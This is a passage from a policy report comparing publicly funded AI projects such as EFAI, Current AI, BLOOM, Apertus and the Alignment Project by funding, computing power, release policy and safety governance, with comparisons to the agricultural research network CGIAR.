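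The EU has a separate plan for up to seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres that companies, researchers and public bodies could use. The EU would contribute up to €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract at least €20 billion from investors. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* puts the big American technology companies' spending plans at about 20 times that total, or roughly €600 billion. Much of that would pay for data centres that serve ordinary customers, but if a tenth went to AI research, it would be 60 times EFAI's starting funds.

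EFAI is therefore unlikely to overtake the leading companies by training larger models. That lowers the marginal risk of what it publishes, but a small laboratory can still produce a strong model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU hours for the final training of V3, one of the best open-weight models at the end of 2024. EFAI's yearly allocation would cover about 35 such runs. A new training method could also matter more than computing power. If EFAI published a way to train capable agents with much less computing power, rivals with far larger computers could use it immediately.

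### Current AI

Current AI is a non-profit that France and several foundations and companies launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The French government gave the first €100 million. Other funders include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Salesforce and Google DeepMind. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) sets out the organisation's aims, which include widening access to good datasets and investing in open-source tools.

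Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, wants a public alternative to commercial AI, free to everyone like the World Wide Web. She says of its backers, "They're not investors, they're funders." Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, illustrates the need with a farmer in rural India who photographs a dying plant but gets little help from today's AI because she speaks no English.

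Current AI has raised money slowly. It announced $400 million at its launch and aimed for $2.5 billion over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*. Seventeen months later, Stanciuc put total commitments at just over $400 million and wrote that the organisation had only begun to spend. To reach its target on time, it would have to raise almost $50 million a month from then on.

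Most of what Current AI plans to support carries little risk. A collection of recorded speech in a minority language could help that farmer but would be nearly useless to an attacker. Datasets still need some care, because once published they are as hard to recall as model weights. Health records can expose patients, and some biological data could teach a model the knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues tried to filter out.

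### Models that public bodies have already released

BLOOM is the oldest of the large public language models. More than 1,000 volunteer researchers from over 70 countries worked on it in a year-long project called BigScience, which the company Hugging Face coordinated. France supplied the computer, a contribution worth about €3 million. Training took about 1.1 million GPU hours, roughly a ninetieth of what EFAI is to receive each year. In July 2022 the team published the weights of BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters and could write in 46 languages.

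BLOOM's licence resembles the seed contract in some ways. It lists forbidden uses, such as harming children or spreading disinformation, and anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must pass on the same restrictions. It also reserves a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if someone breaks the terms, but the developers had no practical way to restrict a copy on somebody else's computer.

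BigScience had no permanent institution to keep improving its model after release. Its planned year of work had ended by the time the model came out, and better open models soon overtook it. CIMMYT, by contrast, could keep improving its wheat for decades because it still employed its breeders after the first release.

Switzerland's Apertus has more lasting support. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released two versions in September 2025, the larger with 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, training methods and code, and documented the data so that others could rebuild it. Their wider research programme has access to more than 20 million GPU hours a year, a fifth of what seven larger contributors plan to give EFAI.

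The developers of Apertus excluded websites whose owners had objected to AI training from the training data, and removed some personal data and toxic text. They also offer an optional filter that blocks personal information from the model's answers after someone has asked for its deletion, and they advise but do not require users to download a new version of the filter every six months.

OpenEuroLLM is a pooled European project with a budget of €37.4 million, of which the EU pays a little over half. About 20 universities, companies and computing centres began work in February 2025 on open models for all the EU's official languages and several others. The partners share the work, but the EU's grant sets the timetable and most of the goals.

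CGIAR worked with partners in the United Arab Emirates to produce AgriLLM, an open language model for farm advice. CGIAR and other organisations contributed agricultural research, and the Abu Dhabi company AI71 did much of the technical work. The most likely danger is bad advice, such as the wrong pesticide dose. Local agronomists could test for this, which would be more useful than testing whether the model helps with biological weapons.

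### Shared computers and shared grants

Switzerland's International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) provides expertise and computing time instead of building a large model. The Swiss foreign ministry and the two federal universities announced it at Davos in January 2024 with partners including Data Science Africa and Finland's supercomputing centre. It supports projects on development problems, especially in countries that lack powerful computers. Its staff can reject a harmful project before it starts and stop a user's access if the work changes.

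The EU is testing a similar idea for its own scientists through a €107 million pilot called RAISE (European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’*). Companies including Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind have promised contributions in kind, which can be computing time, software or access to models (The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026)). In November, a group of institutions from 17 countries won the competition to run a "virtual institute" (Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026)).

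Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is funding competition instead. SPRIND (2026) chose ten teams from five countries to build AI laboratories that can rival those of the United States and China. Each team can get up to €26.5 million, but the €125 million fund can pay that maximum to only four. In the simple race model of Armstrong and colleagues, new teams make the race more dangerous, but these ten are probably too small for now to change how the leading companies behave.

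The Alignment Project funds safety research but does not train a frontier model. The UK AI Security Institute started it in July 2025 with £15 million. Partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, which brought the total to more than £27 million. The first round supported about 60 projects in eight countries. Researchers can get grants of up to £1 million, and some also receive free computing time.

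This design avoids several of the problems in earlier sections. It adds no competitor to the race, it needs no secure storage for secret model weights, and a government can join with a few million pounds. But its total funding is only about 3 per cent of EFAI's initial sum, and some of the money comes from companies whose products the research may criticise. The institute would better protect the fund's independence if it excluded those companies from choosing projects that concern their own models.

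### The projects side by side

| Project | Funders | Money | Computing power | Output | Release policy | Safety provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI | Seven countries, the Commission and companies | Over €1 billion to start | 100 million GPU hours a year, planned | None yet | Open science | Internal rules still to come; EU law on large models |
| Current AI | France, foundations and companies | Over $400 million committed | Unclear | Support for datasets and tools | Free and open | Unclear |
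| BLOOM | Mainly France | About €3 million of computing | 1.1 million GPU hours | Language model, 2022 | Open weights, with forbidden uses | Licence terms |
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | Unclear for the model alone | Over 20 million GPU hours a year for the whole programme | Two language models, 2025 | Open weights, methods and code | Filtered data; updates for personal data |
| OpenEuroLLM | The EU and project partners | €37.4 million | Public European supercomputers | Planned multilingual models | Open | EU law; internal rules unclear |
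| ICAIN | Switzerland and research partners | Unclear | Time on partners' supercomputers | Development projects | Varies by project | Can refuse or end access |
| AgriLLM | UAE partners and CGIAR | Unclear | Unclear | Farm advice model | Open | Unclear |
| Alignment Project | UK, Canada, charities and companies | Over £27 million | Free cloud computing for some grants | Safety research | No frontier model to release | The research itself |

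A project with an "unclear" entry may have a rule that it has not publicised, or may not have needed one yet.

### Who could stop a release?

None of the eight projects is known to have a danger threshold above which it would withhold a model's weights. The purpose of BLOOM and Apertus was openness, and both were behind the best closed models when they came out. Rules for securing their weights would have made little sense because the developers planned to release them. AgriLLM and most of Current AI's work are also unlikely to need a threshold soon.

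EFAI is the project that could need a way to withhold results within a few years. The Élysée sets out what the laboratory will build and how the founders will pay for it, and promises open science, but does not say when EFAI would keep a result secret. EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, the head of Poland's IDEAS research institute (Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026)). The committee's members can advise against releasing a result, but someone else would need the power to stop the release.

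That power could come from EFAI's legal form. The founders plan to use a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a type of body the EU created in 2022 for joint projects between member states. An assembly of its members takes the main decisions and appoints a director. The Commission takes part without a vote but can veto decisions about work that central EU programmes fund. If the consortium runs the laboratory, its statutes could let the assembly or an independent committee halt a release. If it only gives a separate organisation public computing time, it could refuse to give more but might have no say over weights that already exist.

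The EU's AI Act provides an outside check on EFAI. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach that figure, so EFAI could cross the threshold with 7 per cent of its yearly allocation. EFAI would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks and protect the weights against theft. The Commission could demand that EFAI restrict or withdraw the model.

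The Commission would have to act before release. But it helped launch EFAI and has promised to speed up its approval, which gives it a conflict of interest like that of the IAEA's staff. The Commission's AI regulators work in a different office from the people who award research money, but both answer to the same leadership. A testing body outside the Commission, with the right to publish its findings, would make the check more credible.

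Security may be the hardest of these problems for a laboratory that borrows its computers. Public supercomputers serve hundreds of research groups, whose members log in from around the world. In May 2020 intruders used stolen log-in details to break into several European machines, and centres in Britain, Germany and Switzerland had to cut off their users while they investigated. Computing centres have improved their defences since then, but a shared machine is still a poor place to keep a secret model. EFAI would do better to reserve separate hardware for any work it does not intend to publish. If seven countries supply the computing time, the weights of unpublished models should stay at one or two of their sites.

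### Which projects resemble CGIAR

Current AI resembles CGIAR most in how it raises money. Governments and foundations contribute to both voluntarily, expect no profit, and pay for things that poor users can have free. But Current AI is less than two years old and has no comparable network of centres. Its funders also include technology companies that sell AI, whereas CGIAR's funders are mainly governments and foundations.

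The RAISE institute's structure is closer to CGIAR's, since it joins separate institutions in 17 countries. But most of its money comes from the EU budget, and its main purpose is to strengthen European science. Like CGIAR, ICAIN aims to help poorer countries and lets specialised partners keep their own identities, but it is much smaller and distributes access to computers rather than seed.

The Alignment Project resembles CGIAR in a less obvious way. Its donors pay into a common fund for one subject, and researchers in several countries apply for money from it, much as CGIAR's donors can support a shared programme that its centres carry out. The UK institute runs the fund, though, so the project depends on one government for its administration as well as much of its money.

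EFAI resembles CGIAR mainly in its language about openness and pooled resources. Its founders want Europe to depend less on American and Chinese technology and new companies to grow out of the research. According to CFG, the earlier initiative was meant to hand over successful ventures once private investors could take them on. CGIAR, by contrast, usually takes on what companies neglect. A poor country outside the EU may benefit from EFAI's published papers, but it has no reason to expect a seat on the assembly.

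This matters for safety as well as fairness, because a laboratory trying to catch up is under more pressure to cut precautions than one that serves neglected users. EFAI could at least protect its safety budget, as CGIAR protects funding for its genebanks.

### Pledges and working laboratories

Announcements are a poor guide to how much new money a project will have. The computing time for EFAI may come from supercomputers that governments had already decided to buy, so the same machine could appear in two announcements. Companies can also contribute chips or cloud services instead of cash and value them at list price. The Élysée does not break down the €800 million into cash and contributions in kind. If public computing time is valued at €2 per GPU hour, the five-year contribution of 500 million hours would be worth €1 billion, as much as the entire initial sum. EFAI could therefore afford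 much less if the initial sum already includes some of that computing time.

The projects so far are even less informative about control. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) points out that the EU increasingly steers AI through funding programmes and partnerships, which are harder for outsiders to scrutinise than legislation. A parliament examining a draft law can ask who may stop a dangerous release, whereas a partnership agreement may settle that question in a contract the public never sees.

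The first useful evidence about EFAI will therefore come from its statutes and its first budget. The statutes should show who votes, whether a private partner can get early access to results, and who may block a publication. The budget should show how much goes to security and testing. If EFAI starts work in the spring of 2027 without these rules, it will have to negotiate them with researchers it recruited on a promise of openness.
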